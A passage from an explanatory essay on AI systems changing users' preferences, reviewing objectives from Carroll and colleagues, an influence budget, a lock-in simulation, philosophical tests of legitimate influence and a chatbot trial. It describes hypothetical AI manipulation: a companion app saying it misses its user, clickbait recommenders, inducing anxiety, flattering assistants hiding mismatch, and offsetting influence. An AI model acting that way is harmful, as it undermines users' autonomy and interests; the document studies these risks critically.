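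This assumes that neither kind of help affects anyone's ranking. Suppose that helping with overtime makes work slightly more rewarding and lowers the yearly chance of reversal from 20% to 19%. The two distributions would then differ, so the constraint would rule out that help. If helping with free evenings raised the chance to 21%, the constraint would rule that out too. Unless some mixture of the two canceled out exactly, the assistant would have to do nothing. The constraint requires exact equality, but an assistant that someone uses every day will almost always affect her a little.

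The constrained system does nothing in all five examples for which Carroll and colleagues list the best policies, including Bob, Derek and the clickbait user. In the clickbait example, doing nothing means showing news. This is good for Bob and Derek, but more doubtful for Diana, the tired woman with the AI personal trainer, who never gets the nudge she would later be glad of.

The constraint also protects changes that few people would want to protect. Suppose a user has a 30% chance of picking up a gambling habit from her friends, and a warning from her assistant would reduce it to 10%. The constraint forbids the warning, which would change the distribution of her future preferences, but leaves her friends free to influence her.

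Some real influence passes the test. In the earlier case of users waiting to hear about a promotion, the assistant changed which users came to put family first, but the distribution of paths stayed the same. A constrained assistant could make such a swap, and would have a reason to if it led to higher scores.

An error in the baseline could make the prohibition on influencing people require the assistant to influence them. Suppose 10% of people in a control group reverse their ranking each year, and the designers take this as the natural rate, but 20% of their own users would reverse theirs without any influence from the assistant. An assistant that did nothing would then appear to be influencing people. To satisfy the constraint, it would have to prevent half of the reversals, which is lock-in.

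### Requiring every version of the person to agree

The last objective, ParetoUD, doesn't try to measure or prevent influence. It asks whether every version of the person would rather have the system than not. Let EU_θ(π) be the average total score that the person in state θ gives to policy π. The policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ the person could reach

Doing nothing always passes this test, so the objective also requires Pareto efficiency. This means that no other policy passing the test is at least as good for every version of the person and better for at least one.

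Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The AI system can encourage either career or leave Taylor stuck. Suppose undecided Taylor scores each career at 5, Taylor the cook scores cooking at 10 and teaching at 2, and Taylor the teacher does the reverse. All three score being stuck at 0. They disagree about the best outcome, but each prefers either career to being stuck, so ParetoUD allows the system to encourage one. Constrained real-time reward would forbid this influence.

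The rule doesn't determine which career to encourage, and the paper breaks ties arbitrarily. Carroll and colleagues mention methods for sharing the benefit fairly among the selves as further work. Simple agreement has the advantage over such methods of needing no common scale, because it compares each self's scores only with that self's own scores for inaction.

The weakness is that any version of the person can veto a policy. Natural Bob scores showing the content at −100 and inaction at 10, so he blocks showing it. Believing Bob would block any policy he scored below inaction. Only inaction is left, and since Diana's model is identical, it is also the only option left to her trainer. Carroll and colleagues say that if a system has no unambiguously good actions, designers may need to ask whether to build it at all.

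One answer gives a veto to every version of the person the system could create, including versions it would never create in practice. Suppose an assistant can remind a user about vaccinations, and she would welcome the reminders however she developed on her own. If some possible policy could turn her into a committed opponent of vaccines, that opponent could block the reminders. A more persuasive assistant could turn her into more people who would object, so it might be permitted to do less.

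A policy that passes ParetoUD can still leave the person worse off by their own account. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, but he always drinks one less than his target. The assistant can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. ParetoUD permits this because every version of Charlie, including the anxious one, prefers drinking two units to drinking one. But unworried Charlie scored his original day at −1, and anxious Charlie scores his new day at −5. The anxiety lowers his score whatever he drinks, so it cancels out when ParetoUD compares two policies from his point of view. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess.

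Unambiguous desirability is related to a debate about nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices without forcing them. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person afterwards judges that it left them better off. Richard Pettigrew objected that the nudge may have manipulated that judgement, and suggested that the person should approve of the nudge both before and after it. Unambiguous desirability extends Pettigrew's condition to a whole policy and to every state the person could reach.

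### Inaction or a judgement about the person

The table shows the best policy under each objective for three of the examples. Bob starts in his natural state and the interaction lasts at least three steps. For privileged reward, the designer has chosen the starting self's preferences as the standard.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | Clickbait user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Shows conspiracy content | Does nothing | News, then clickbait on the last step |
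| Final | Shows conspiracy content | Encourages poetry until the last step | News |
| Initial | Does nothing | Encourages poetry | Clickbait |
| Natural-shifts | Does nothing | Encourages poetry | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | Does nothing | Does nothing | News |
| Myopic | Does nothing | May encourage poetry | Clickbait until she loses trust |
| Privileged | Does nothing | Encourages poetry | Clickbait |
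| ParetoUD | Does nothing | Does nothing | News |

Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid a questionable result in all three cases, and both do so by choosing inaction every time. Carroll and colleagues conclude from comparisons like these that designers must trade off two risks. They can accept only what is unambiguously good and risk favouring systems that do very little, or make contestable judgements about which influence is acceptable and risk getting them wrong.

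The examples support this conclusion for the eight objectives, but not for every possible one. Carroll and colleagues say only that a straightforward solution may not exist. Apart from the designer's choice of a privileged self, the objectives use only the scores and the probabilities of moving between cognitive states, which are the same for Bob and Diana. An objective that used more facts about each case might therefore do better.

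Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help friends and children whose preferences are changing without a unified theory of how to do it. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because a friend usually gains little from making you easier to please, whereas companies often build AI systems under commercial pressures that conflict with their users' interests, as the paper notes.

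*Constructive Alignment* (2026) draws on these results and describes ParetoUD as a conservative criterion. It attributes manipulation, lock-in and excessive caution to which preferences an objective takes into account, and argues that alignment remains underdetermined until someone decides which of a person's changing preferences should count.

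## Two proposals of 2026: a limit on influence and faster tracking of preferences

Two papers from 2026 seek a more practical approach than banning all influence. In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran propose allowing some influence but limiting how much. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero worry more about assistants that hold people to their old values, and suggest that assistants update their picture of the user faster.

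### A budget and a cap

Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into four layers. Short-term wants are urges, such as the urge to watch one more episode. Instrumental goals are means to an end, such as taking a course to get a better job. Identity covers lasting commitments about what kind of person one is, and values are abstract priorities such as security or achievement. The layers can conflict, and together they make up the person's preference state, written θ_t at step t.

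The assistant tries to improve the person's estimated well-being within five constraints. Inner coherence limits how much conflict may build up between the layers, as when someone takes on extra work to support a family and the work starts to harm the family. Reflective endorsement limits how much the person would want to revise what happened, judged by her final preferences, so it shares a weakness with final reward. Epistemic integrity requires that the average error in the factual beliefs behind her preferences doesn't grow. Empowerment under uncertainty requires the assistant to keep more of her options open the less sure it is of what she wants.

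The remaining constraint is bounded influence. Write π for the assistant's policy and π₀ for a reference policy. The divergence at step t is

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

where E is the average preference state under each policy and d is a measure of distance. The policy must satisfy two limits:

Σ_t Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max for every t

B is a budget for the whole period, and δ_max is a cap at each step. If B were zero, the average preferences would have to match the reference exactly, which is close to constrained real-time reward.

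Kanwal and Tran ran no experiments, suggest no values for B or δ_max, and leave the choice of the distance d open. That choice matters because all four layers share the same distance. If a designer weighted the layers equally, a new taste for detective series could use up as much of the budget as a change in what someone values most.

### A small push every week for a year

Suppose an assistant raises a user's score for free time by 0.1 points a week, on top of any change that would have happened anyway. She wouldn't notice this in any single week. After 52 weeks, her score is 5.2 points higher than it would have been, which is about the size of the assistant's influence on Nora. The designers have set the cap at 1 point and the budget at 20.

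| Week | Distance from the baseline | Sum of distances so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 5.5 |
| 11 | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| 19 | 1.9 | 19.0 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 21.0 |
| 52 | 5.2 | 137.8 |

Under the formulas, the cap catches the assistant in week 11 and the budget would catch it in week 20.

Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change and call δ_max the maximum "single-step shift", but their formula measures how far the person is from the baseline, not how far she moved that week. A speed limit would compare this week's distance with last week's. That difference is always 0.1 in this example, so the 1-point speed limit that the paper's wording suggests would never stop the assistant, and only the budget would.

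A speed limit would also allow late influence. If the assistant did nothing for 47 weeks and then pushed the user by 0.9 points in each of the last five, she would end the year 4.5 points from her baseline. No weekly step would exceed 1 point, and her weekly distances from baseline would sum to 13.5, which is within the budget. The cap as written prevents this because it limits her total distance from baseline.

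Even the ceiling allows very slow change to add up if the designers reset the baseline each year. At 0.01 points a week, the user ends the first year 0.52 points from the baseline, and the distances sum to 13.8, so the assistant stays within both limits. If the designers then measure her preferences again and forecast a new baseline from them each year, the assistant can stay within both limits every year and still move her by the same 5.2 points over ten years. Keeping the original baseline would reveal this, but somebody would have to forecast how she would have developed over ten years without the assistant.

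### Lasting changes and good teaching

The budget adds up distances, so a lasting change counts again every week. If one conversation in the first week leaves a user 0.5 points higher permanently, the total passes 20 in week 41, even if the assistant hasn't influenced her since.

Researchers who study the side effects of AI agents ran into the same problem earlier. They penalise an agent for leaving the world different from a baseline, such as the world in which it never acted. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) gives the example of an agent that earns a reward for rescuing a vase. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the penalty continues for as long as it stays unbroken. The agent may therefore collect the reward and then get rid of the vase. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side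 Effects*, call this offsetting. An assistant that had nearly exhausted its budget could have a similar incentive. If its recipes had taught a user to love cooking, it could stay within the limit by putting her off cooking again.

Using the person's starting state as the baseline is no better. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) reports that this baseline makes agents interfere with their surroundings. Applied to a person, it would make the AI resist changes in her preferences that it didn't cause.

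A stepwise baseline avoids both problems by comparing the agent's action with doing nothing from the present state. For the weekly push, though, this comparison would give an influence of 0.1 points every time and never show the total of 5.2. Doing nothing from the present state can also be dangerous. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a highway, which would probably crash if it did nothing.

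They add that some offsetting is desirable. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again, or the wind may knock over a vase inside. Likewise, an assistant whose reminders have accidentally made someone anxious should undo that. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the field needs a new baseline that allows this kind of offsetting and prevents the undesirable kind.

Another difficulty is that good teaching changes what people want. For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as the reference. Suppose a pupil's interest in maths would be 30 without tutoring, 45 with a human tutor and 48 with an AI tutor. The AI tutor's influence is 18 points measured against no tutoring but only 3 measured against the human tutor, so a cap of 5 points would permit the AI tutor only if the human tutor is the reference.

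If the human tutor is the reference, an AI tutor that bored the pupil and left her interest at 30 would break the limit, as it should. An AI tutor that raised her interest to 60 would also break it, because the limit applies to the size of the difference from the reference, whatever its direction. Kanwal and Tran also concede that a no-intervention baseline is not enough when a person's existing path contains harm, such as addiction, where intervening may be necessary to preserve her agency. The designer therefore has to decide which influence is normal before using the formula to measure any excess.

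The formula may also miss the influence of the product's design, which Kanwal and Tran model separately from the assistant's actions because designers control it. If both policies run in an app that asks every evening how the user's day went, the effect of that question is part of the baseline, so the limits don't apply to it.

### The cost of anchoring people to their past

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, simulated a whole society instead of one user. Each simulated person has a list of 60 numbers, V, representing her values. Her assistant keeps a model of them, M. A third list, E, represents the values that would serve her best in present conditions, and E moves over time. Leaving out a small random term and a pull towards the average of her social contacts, the changes at each step are

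change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

The weight w sets how fast she learns from her surroundings, and λ sets how fast the assistant updates its model of her. Because M is a running average of her past values, α sets how strongly the assistant pulls her back towards them. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but note that this usage may not be standard and that one could also read α as AI influence.

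Utility is exp(−2‖V − E‖²), which is 1 when a person's values V fit the conditions E perfectly and falls as the two move apart. She can also delegate tasks to the assistant, in which case utility depends on how well M fits the conditions instead. She delegates more when M is closer to her values.

By default, the simulation ran for 10,000 steps with 1,000 pairs of users and assistants. Of the 60 dimensions, 40 were common to everyone and 20 were specific to the person's group. E moved by 0.002 per step, α and λ were both 0.1, and w was 0.05. At higher values of α, final utility was lower and people's values ended up further from E.

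For a single user and an E that moves steadily in one direction at speed v, they derive how far she lags behind. Their formula can be written as

lag = (v / w)(1 + α / λ)

Someone with no assistant has a lag of v / w, because learning takes time. The rest of the lag, (v / w)(α / λ), comes from the assistant's influence, and in this model it is pure lock-in. The table uses their equations with the default values of v and w. The last column shows roughly how many steps the remaining gap takes to halve after a sudden change in E.

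| Pull towards the past (α) | Updating speed (λ) | Lag | Utility from her own values | Steps to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0.04 | 0.997 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.987 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.891 | 89 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.987 | 28 |

At the default settings, the assistant doubles the lag but lowers utility by only about 1%. The loss becomes serious when the pull is strong or conditions change abruptly. Tomašev and colleagues simulated a sudden shift of 0.8 in E and counted the steps until average utility returned to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took longer as α rose, and much longer when α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1. In a harsher test, E shifted by 1.5 at step 30 of 150. People with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while people with α = 0.5 stayed far from E and kept using their assistants.

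They kept using them because the gap between a user and her assistant's model settles at v / λ, whatever α is. A user who judges the assistant by how well it matches her would see the same small mismatch whether the pull is strong or weak. The researchers call this a trust trap, and a flattering assistant that hides the mismatch makes it worse.

They also prove that, in the single-user case with steady drift, every increase in α adds to the total error, so no fixed positive level is best. This result depends heavily on the model's definition of utility as fit with E, which makes anyone who holds on to her values while conditions change worse off by definition. A person who keeps opposing torture while her country comes to accept it would count as maladapted. Tomašev and colleagues admit that the model doesn't distinguish adaptive drift from harmful drift, and that anchoring could protect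 people if society moved towards eroding human rights.

### Rapid updating

The proposed remedy is to raise λ. In the table, increasing it from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the lag of a strongly anchored user from 0.24 to 0.08. Tomašev and colleagues warn that rapid adjustment may cause unwanted oscillations and be hard to implement.

They also tried changing the settings during a sudden shift. When they weakened only the pull, the assistant's model stayed near the old values, and the assistant drew the user back toward them once the pull recovered. Speeding up the model's tracking (λ) at the same time prevented most of this. But both adjustments depend on the distance between V and E, so the assistant would need to know which values suit the new conditions. The researchers say real systems would have to use proxy signals. If the proxy were the majority's opinion, the assistant would weaken its pull whenever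 the user disagreed with most people.

A simpler kind of rapid updating doesn't need E. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) built agents for online shopping and robot tasks that keep a written memory of each user's preferences and revise it when the user corrects them. In one example, an agent serves Kate tea because she has said she prefers it when sleepy. She now wants coffee, so she tells the agent and it updates its memory. Liang and colleagues prove that, when the agent isn't otherwise uncertain, it makes at most one mistake per change of preference if it updates after the first error. If an agent never learns from such corrections, its mistakes grow in proportion to the number of tasks.

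Their measure of error compares each action with the best one under the user's current preferences, so it would treat a preference the agent had induced as the true one. Such a preference might not even cause an error. If the agent always brought coffee and Kate gradually came to like it, she would have nothing to correct, and the memory would list coffee as her preference.

The same is true of the simulated assistants, because the update λ(V − M) depends on the person's present values and not on what caused them. A fast-tracking assistant would learn Nora's score of 55 without separating the 10 points of her own drift from the 5 points of its influence, and a slow-tracking one would lag behind both changes.

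In the basic model, rapid updating works well because the assistant can pull a user only towards her own past, and this pull disappears when its model matches her. Tomašev and colleagues add other kinds of influence in their appendix, including a version in which the assistant's model is also drawn towards a fixed set of values chosen by its developer. Suppose that on one dimension the developer's value is 0 and the user would settle at 1 without the assistant. With α, λ and the developer's weight all at 0.1, she settles at 0.5. Raising λ to 0.5 moves her to 0.75, which is closer to 1, but the assistant now treats 0.75 as her own value.

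In another version, the user learns about the world partly through the assistant. If half of what she learns is filtered through the assistant's model of her, her lag at the default settings rises from 0.08 to 0.18. Faster updating reduces the lag, but never below 0.08, which is twice the lag of someone without an assistant. The assistant could know her present values perfectly and still slow her down, because half of what she took for news about the world would be her own opinions.

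## Judging a change by how it came about

The limits in *Constructive Alignment* apply to how far an assistant moves someone from her baseline, whatever means it uses. A good teacher and a cult might move a person equally far, but most of us would object only to the cult. In *Premise one*, part of a series of essays on AI and changing values, Ammann (2023) lays the groundwork for judging a change by the process that produced it. In her summary for a workshop, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, she says designers should build systems that neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes.

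### Three people who come to love jazz

Ammann first argues that values really do change. A person may replace a value, as when a meat-eater becomes a vegetarian for moral reasons. They may add one, by coming to value compassion as well as courage. Or they may refine one, by deciding that honesty rules out misleading people as well as lying to them. In each case the person could have developed differently, so the new value wasn't already present in them.

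Ammann judges the legitimacy of a change by how it came about, not by whether the new value is a good one. She takes the term "legitimacy" from political philosophy, where it refers to the procedures of institutions. She avoids judging the new value because a change of values also changes the standard for judging it, which is why Nora's three judges can disagree.

She illustrates the idea with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening closely and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult devoted to jazz, which uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love the music. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system starts recommending many videos about it, and a few weeks later Finley is obsessed. Since all three end up with the same taste, any difference between the cases must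 lie in how they acquired it.

Ammann suggests that the difference is how much the person determined the process herself, and whether she could still slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up at any time. Elsa may have joined the cult freely, but its methods then undermined her control. Finley's case is mixed because nobody coerced Finley, but Finley didn't set out to like jazz, and the recommender served a company's interests and may have encouraged compulsive viewing.

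Ammann presents this criterion as a starting point. She allows for degrees of legitimacy and grey areas, and she wants to test the criterion on parenting and education, where the person who changes usually isn't in charge. The criterion is also hard to apply to people who give up control on purpose, such as someone who enters a clinic to stop drinking and asks the staff not to let her leave for two weeks, even if she changes her mind. Ammann sees the appeal of such cases. She also accepts that her criterion would forbid some good changes, such as making everyone in the world peaceful by pressing a button.

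### A music pupil and a lonely user

Two invented cases show how such tests work. Ines is ten, and her parents sign her up for piano lessons she doesn't want. Her tutor picks pieces she will enjoy, praises her and plays to her at the end of each lesson. Two years later she loves music and practises without being told.

Martin is lonely after moving to a new city, so he installs a companion app. It is always available, usually agrees with him and tells him every evening that it has missed him. A year later he prefers its company to his friends' and turns down most of their invitations.

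Most people would welcome Ines's change and worry about Martin's. A simple reading of Ammann's criterion gives the opposite result, because Ines didn't choose the lessons and can't stop them without her parents' permission, whereas Martin chose the app and can delete it at any time. Defending the common reaction therefore requires a more precise account of what makes a process legitimate. Philosophers have offered at least four conditions: that the person understood the influence, could have resisted it, agreed to it beforehand, or endorses the result afterwards.

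### Understanding the influence

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to analyse adaptive preferences, which are preferences that adjust to what a person can get. Elster objected to the adjustment happening without people's awareness, not to their wanting what is available, and he contrasted it with deliberately training oneself to be content with less. If a preference adjusted without the person's awareness, satisfying it is poor evidence that the person is well off.

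Martin's preference may be partly adaptive. He has few friends in the new city, and deciding that friends are tiring makes this easier to bear. The app gives him something to prefer instead.

Donald Bruckner replied in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that many such preferences are rational. A woman who loses her hearing and comes to care more about painting than concerts has adapted to her situation, and few people would tell her that her love of painting isn't genuine. Bruckner relies on the person's own appraisal of the preference to separate good adaptations from bad ones, so his approach has the same difficulties as endorsement.

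If legitimacy required people to understand an influence while it was happening, the tutor's influence would be illegitimate along with the app's, because Ines doesn't know that her tutor chooses easy, pleasing pieces to keep her interested. A less strict version requires only that the new preference would survive an explanation. If someone told Ines about the easy pieces when she was 16, she would probably laugh and go on playing. If Martin learned that the app tells every user it has missed them, he might value its company less. This version gives the expected answer in both cases, although some people in Martin's position would know the messages were automatic and enjoy them anyway.

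Researchers can't apply this test just by asking people what influenced them. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported asking passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered. Similarly, Martin could sincerely say he has discovered that he is an introvert, whether that is true or the app led him to think so.

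### Being able to resist

Elster also suggested a way to check whether necessity has shaped a want. If someone wants to do something and is free both to do it and not to do it, she can't want it merely because she has no alternative. Martin passes this check in the first month, when his friends still invite him out. By the twelfth month they may have stopped asking. He can still delete the app, but he can't easily get back the evenings with them that he would have chosen instead.

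*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) similarly warns that an AI may act on a person's stated goal while gradually reducing her ability to revise it. It distinguishes satisfying an induced preference from the flourishing that comes with an informed commitment that a person endorses on reflection and can still revise.

Asking whether a person can later revise a change suits Ines's case better than asking whether she could refuse it at the time. She can't refuse the lessons at ten, but at 16 she can give up the piano, knowing what she is giving up. The lessons have given her more options, while Martin now has fewer. The tutor passes this version of the test, but it is doubtful that the app does.

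Many institutions shape preferences without waiting for consent. *Constructive Alignment* mentions public health campaigns against smoking and Aristotle's view that moral education should train desire through habit. It adds that medical ethics distinguishes autonomous preferences from those formed under coercion or illness, and treats people differently depending on their capacity to decide. Children have less of this capacity than an adult like Martin, which helps to justify the piano lessons. One risk is that a company that regards its users' preferences as distorted could use this argument to justify changing them.

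The test is also hard to apply to someone who doesn't want to stop, because she never finds out whether she could. If Martin has never tried a week without the app, nobody knows whether he can't stop using it or is simply happy using it.

### Agreeing beforehand

A request seems to make influence more acceptable. In the survey behind *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that promotes a position and tries to influence users, and many of them wanted it to leave the decision to the human. But some respondents made exceptions to their wishes when the user has expressly asked for something. A person who asks a chatbot to talk her out of smoking, for instance, is asking it to promote a position and influence her.

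Martin also made a request, but only for company, not for a new view of friendship. Accepting the app's terms of service hardly counts as asking for that. Ines asked for nothing, and her parents agreed on her behalf.

Even a clear request may not be an informed one. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that a person can't imagine in advance and that also change what she cares about. In the standard example, a woman deciding whether to have a child can't know what parenthood will be like for her or which of her values will survive it, however many books she reads or parents she talks to. Her consent is therefore uninformed in an important respect. The same applies to Ines, because hearing about a love of music is very different from having one. A strict requirement of informed consent would rule out parenthood as well as the tutor and the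 companion app.

The philosopher Agnes Callard offers a way round part of this problem in *Aspiration* (2018), arguing that people can work rationally towards values they don't yet have. They act on what she calls proleptic reasons, which rest on a partial, indirect sense that something is worth caring about. Daniel has such a reason when he goes to concerts that bore him. Ines may have one too by her second year, if she asks for a harder piece because she senses there is more in it than she can hear. This kind of consent requires a sense of the direction and some control over the steps, but not full knowledge of the result.

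Martin doesn't fit Callard's account because he wanted only to feel less lonely, not to become someone who prefers an app to his friends. But the account doesn't cover Ines in the first months either, or Finley. Many good changes start by accident, with a book left on a train or a friend who needs a fourth player, and the person didn't seek or agree to them.

Designers could instead ask for consent in stages. After three months, the app could tell Martin that he now sees his friends half as often as before and ask whether he wants to continue. This would catch some changes that users don't notice. The app would already have influenced Martin by the time he answered, though less at three months than at twelve.

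### Endorsing the change afterwards

In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) concede that people's later approval doesn't settle whether a nudge was good when the choice involves a transformative experience, because people might be happy with their choice either way. They suggest that welfare may settle some of these cases, though there are serious questions about whether the alternatives can be compared.

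Sunstein had already debated the criterion with the economist Robert Sugden. According to *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 2* (2019), a summary of the exchange, Sugden saw two ways to read the criterion and rejected both. He thought one applied only to problems of self-control, which he considers relatively rare, and the other let the whims of whoever is nudging people override their preferences.

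Collins's *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* quotes a reply to Sunstein about a patient called Thomas, who is deciding whether to have an operation and will be happy with his decision whichever way his doctor nudges him. According to the reply, any nudge that changed Thomas's decision would count as making him better off by his own judgement, so this criterion would approve nudges both towards the operation and away from it.

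Ines and Martin would both endorse their changes, so this test can't distinguish between them. Elsa would endorse her change too. The test has the same weakness as final reward and the endorsement constraint in *Constructive Alignment*, because the influence may have produced the approval.

Pettigrew, who raised this objection against nudges, looks for an alternative in his account of how to choose when one's values will change. On that account, a person gives some weight to the values of her past, present and future selves and chooses the option with the highest weighted total. The table applies a simplified version to the two cases, using invented scores and two equally weighted selves.

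| Course of events | Score from the starting self | Score from the later self | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines has lessons | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Ines has no lessons | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Martin uses the app | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Martin doesn't use the app | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The example was built to match the common reaction, so these figures favour the lessons and count against the app. If Martin's later self had 60% of the weight instead of half, using the app would score 6.2 and come out ahead. The result therefore depends on the weights, and critics can reasonably ask who sets them.

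The last row also relies on an unstated estimate, because its "later self" is Martin as he would be after a year without the app. If he had become lonelier by then and scored his year at 4, the average without the app would be 5, and the app would pass. So anyone who applies the weighted test has to forecast how Martin would have changed on his own.

### Ordinary cases and the evidence they need

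Cases like Martin's are difficult partly by design, but in many ordinary cases the four tests agree. Suppose a user asks an assistant whether to take a job abroad. It gives its opinion, its reasons and the best argument against them, and after sleeping on it, she decides to go. She understood the influence, could have ignored it and had asked for it, and if she is still glad a year later, nobody has much reason to object. An app that hides paid promotion, makes cancelling difficult and exploits a bereavement to sell subscriptions fails the first three tests, even if some of its customers end up satisfied. Ammann needs to claim only that there is a real difference between such cases, even if people still disagree about those in the middle.

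Applying the tests to a real interaction requires a different kind of evidence for each.

| Test | Evidence to collect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Understood | What the assistant disclosed; whether the new preference survives an explanation | Influence that neither the user nor the designers have noticed |
| Could resist | Attempts to stop or cut down, and how the product responded; whether the alternatives are still available | Dependence in a user who never tries to stop |
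| Agreed beforehand | The user's request, its scope and any later renewals | Effects outside the scope that nobody could foresee |
| Endorses afterwards | Ratings before, during and after, including some after a break from the product | Approval that the influence produced and that outlasts the break |

Chat logs contain some of this evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives instructions for classifying conversations in which an AI distorts a user's value judgements, including cases where the AI delivers confident moral verdicts and the user adopts them "without critical engagement". Logs can show that a user asked for reasons, argued or changed the subject, but not what the user thought about outside the chat.

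Uncritical agreement is also ambiguous. If an assistant tells a user that her brother behaved selfishly and she replies "you're right", the assistant may have changed her mind, or she may already have thought so. The definition in *Who's in Charge?* refers to changes that don't reflect the user's authentic values, so a classifier has to infer those values from the conversation.

### Whether the tests avoid separating drift from influence

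When the tests apply only to the assistant's conduct, they don't require separating AI-caused change from the person's own. A regulator could forbid companion apps from claiming to miss their users without knowing whether such claims change anyone's preferences, and wouldn't have to estimate how Martin would have developed without the app. Similarly, a court can punish attempted fraud even if the victim keeps her money.

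Separating the causes of a change also matters less when every possible cause is legitimate. If Nora came to value free time because of her father's illness, her new friend and some frank conversations with her assistant, and all of these pass the tests, her new ranking deserves respect no matter how much each one contributed.

Knowing which cause produced a change becomes necessary when only some of the causes are acceptable. Suppose Martin's app uses manipulative messages, but he would have drifted away from his friends anyway, because his new job left him tired and they had all started families. The app's conduct is equally bad whether or not it had any effect. But to decide whether to act on Martin's present preference, an assistant needs to know if the messages produced it. If they didn't, ignoring his preference would punish him for the app's failed attempt to manipulate him.

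Informed consent also depends on telling the two kinds of change apart. Before Martin could agree to the risk that an app would weaken his friendships, somebody would have to tell him how large that risk was. Estimating it would require comparing people who used the app with people who didn't.

Both drift and AI influence can produce legitimate or illegitimate changes. If a cult had given Elsa her love of jazz while she happened to be using an assistant, the change would count as her own drift, because it would have happened without the assistant. *Constructive Alignment* cites feminist and critical race scholarship arguing that power relations systematically shape preferences about work, care and obedience. A baseline without AI includes all of these influences. An assistant that honestly helped a woman question what her family had taught her to want would have influenced her. That influence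 could pass all four tests, while the preferences she would otherwise have kept might fail them.

Ammann's second worry is about systems that prevent legitimate change, the problem a study of the process is least likely to detect. She imagines George, who asks an AI assistant which hobby or community to try. If it bases every suggestion on the values he already has, he may never come across the kind of life he would have learned to love. He could ask for each suggestion, understand it, feel free to ignore it and be pleased with it afterwards. The logs would contain nothing to object to. As with any lock-in, only a comparison with people who chose their hobbies without the assistant could reveal the loss.

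## Randomised trials of chatbots, from ten minutes to a month

Only a comparison with other people could reveal a loss like George's, and a randomised trial is the most reliable way to make that comparison. In most of the trials below, though, the comparison group also used AI, so those trials can show how the effects of different kinds of AI use compare, but not what would have happened without AI.

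### Ten minutes with a thinking partner

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether a short conversation with a chatbot changes which values people put first. The 200 participants, all US adults, completed three rounds in a single session that typically lasted about half an hour. In each round, they read a real request for advice posted on Reddit, wrote their own advice and answered a questionnaire about their values. One request came from someone deciding whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay in a city their partner liked.

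Nobody used AI in the first or third round. In the second, 150 participants discussed the request with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (50 people each) for up to ten minutes before writing their advice. The researchers instructed all three models to act as a "thinking partner" and not to promote values or recommend a decision. The remaining 50 people read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations in the same chat window and couldn't reply to it.

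The questionnaire contains short descriptions of people, and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how much each one resembles them. Someone who rates everything 5 has the same priorities as someone who rates everything 3, so the researchers subtracted each person's average from their ratings. They then calculated personal focus, which is the weight a person gives to openness to change and self-enhancement (such as achievement and power) minus the weight they give to conservation (such as security and tradition) and the welfare of others. A score of zero means the two sides matter equally.

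The researchers estimated the effect of a conversation by subtracting the reading group's change from the chat group's. By round 2, personal focus had risen by 0.43 points more among ChatGPT users than among readers, 0.38 more among Claude users and 0.31 more among Gemini users. In standard deviations, these effects are 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37, which is moderate and about as large as psychologists usually get when they try to change people's reported values. Most of the shift came from self-enhancement. Participants cared more about success, but their raw ratings of concern for others hardly changed.

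The third questionnaire came at the end of a round that took about six minutes. By then, the chat groups' scores differed from the readers' by −0.06 to +0.08, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The chat groups' scores had fallen by 0.20 to 0.27, while the readers' had risen by 0.11. The readers had been drifting towards personal focus throughout the session, perhaps because the dilemmas or the questions made them think about their own interests. The chat groups were still somewhat more personally focused than when they started, and without the readers for comparison, a researcher could have mistaken this for a lasting effect of the chatbots. Groups of 50 are also too small to rule out a lasting difference of, say, 0.2 points.

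To avoid asking the same questions three times, Rahman and colleagues split the 57 descriptions into three sets of 19. Average scores on some values differed between the sets by up to 0.37 points, about as much as the effect itself. They rotated the sets so that every group had the same mix in every round, which keeps the comparison between groups fair. A single participant's scores, though, might change between two rounds only because the set changed.

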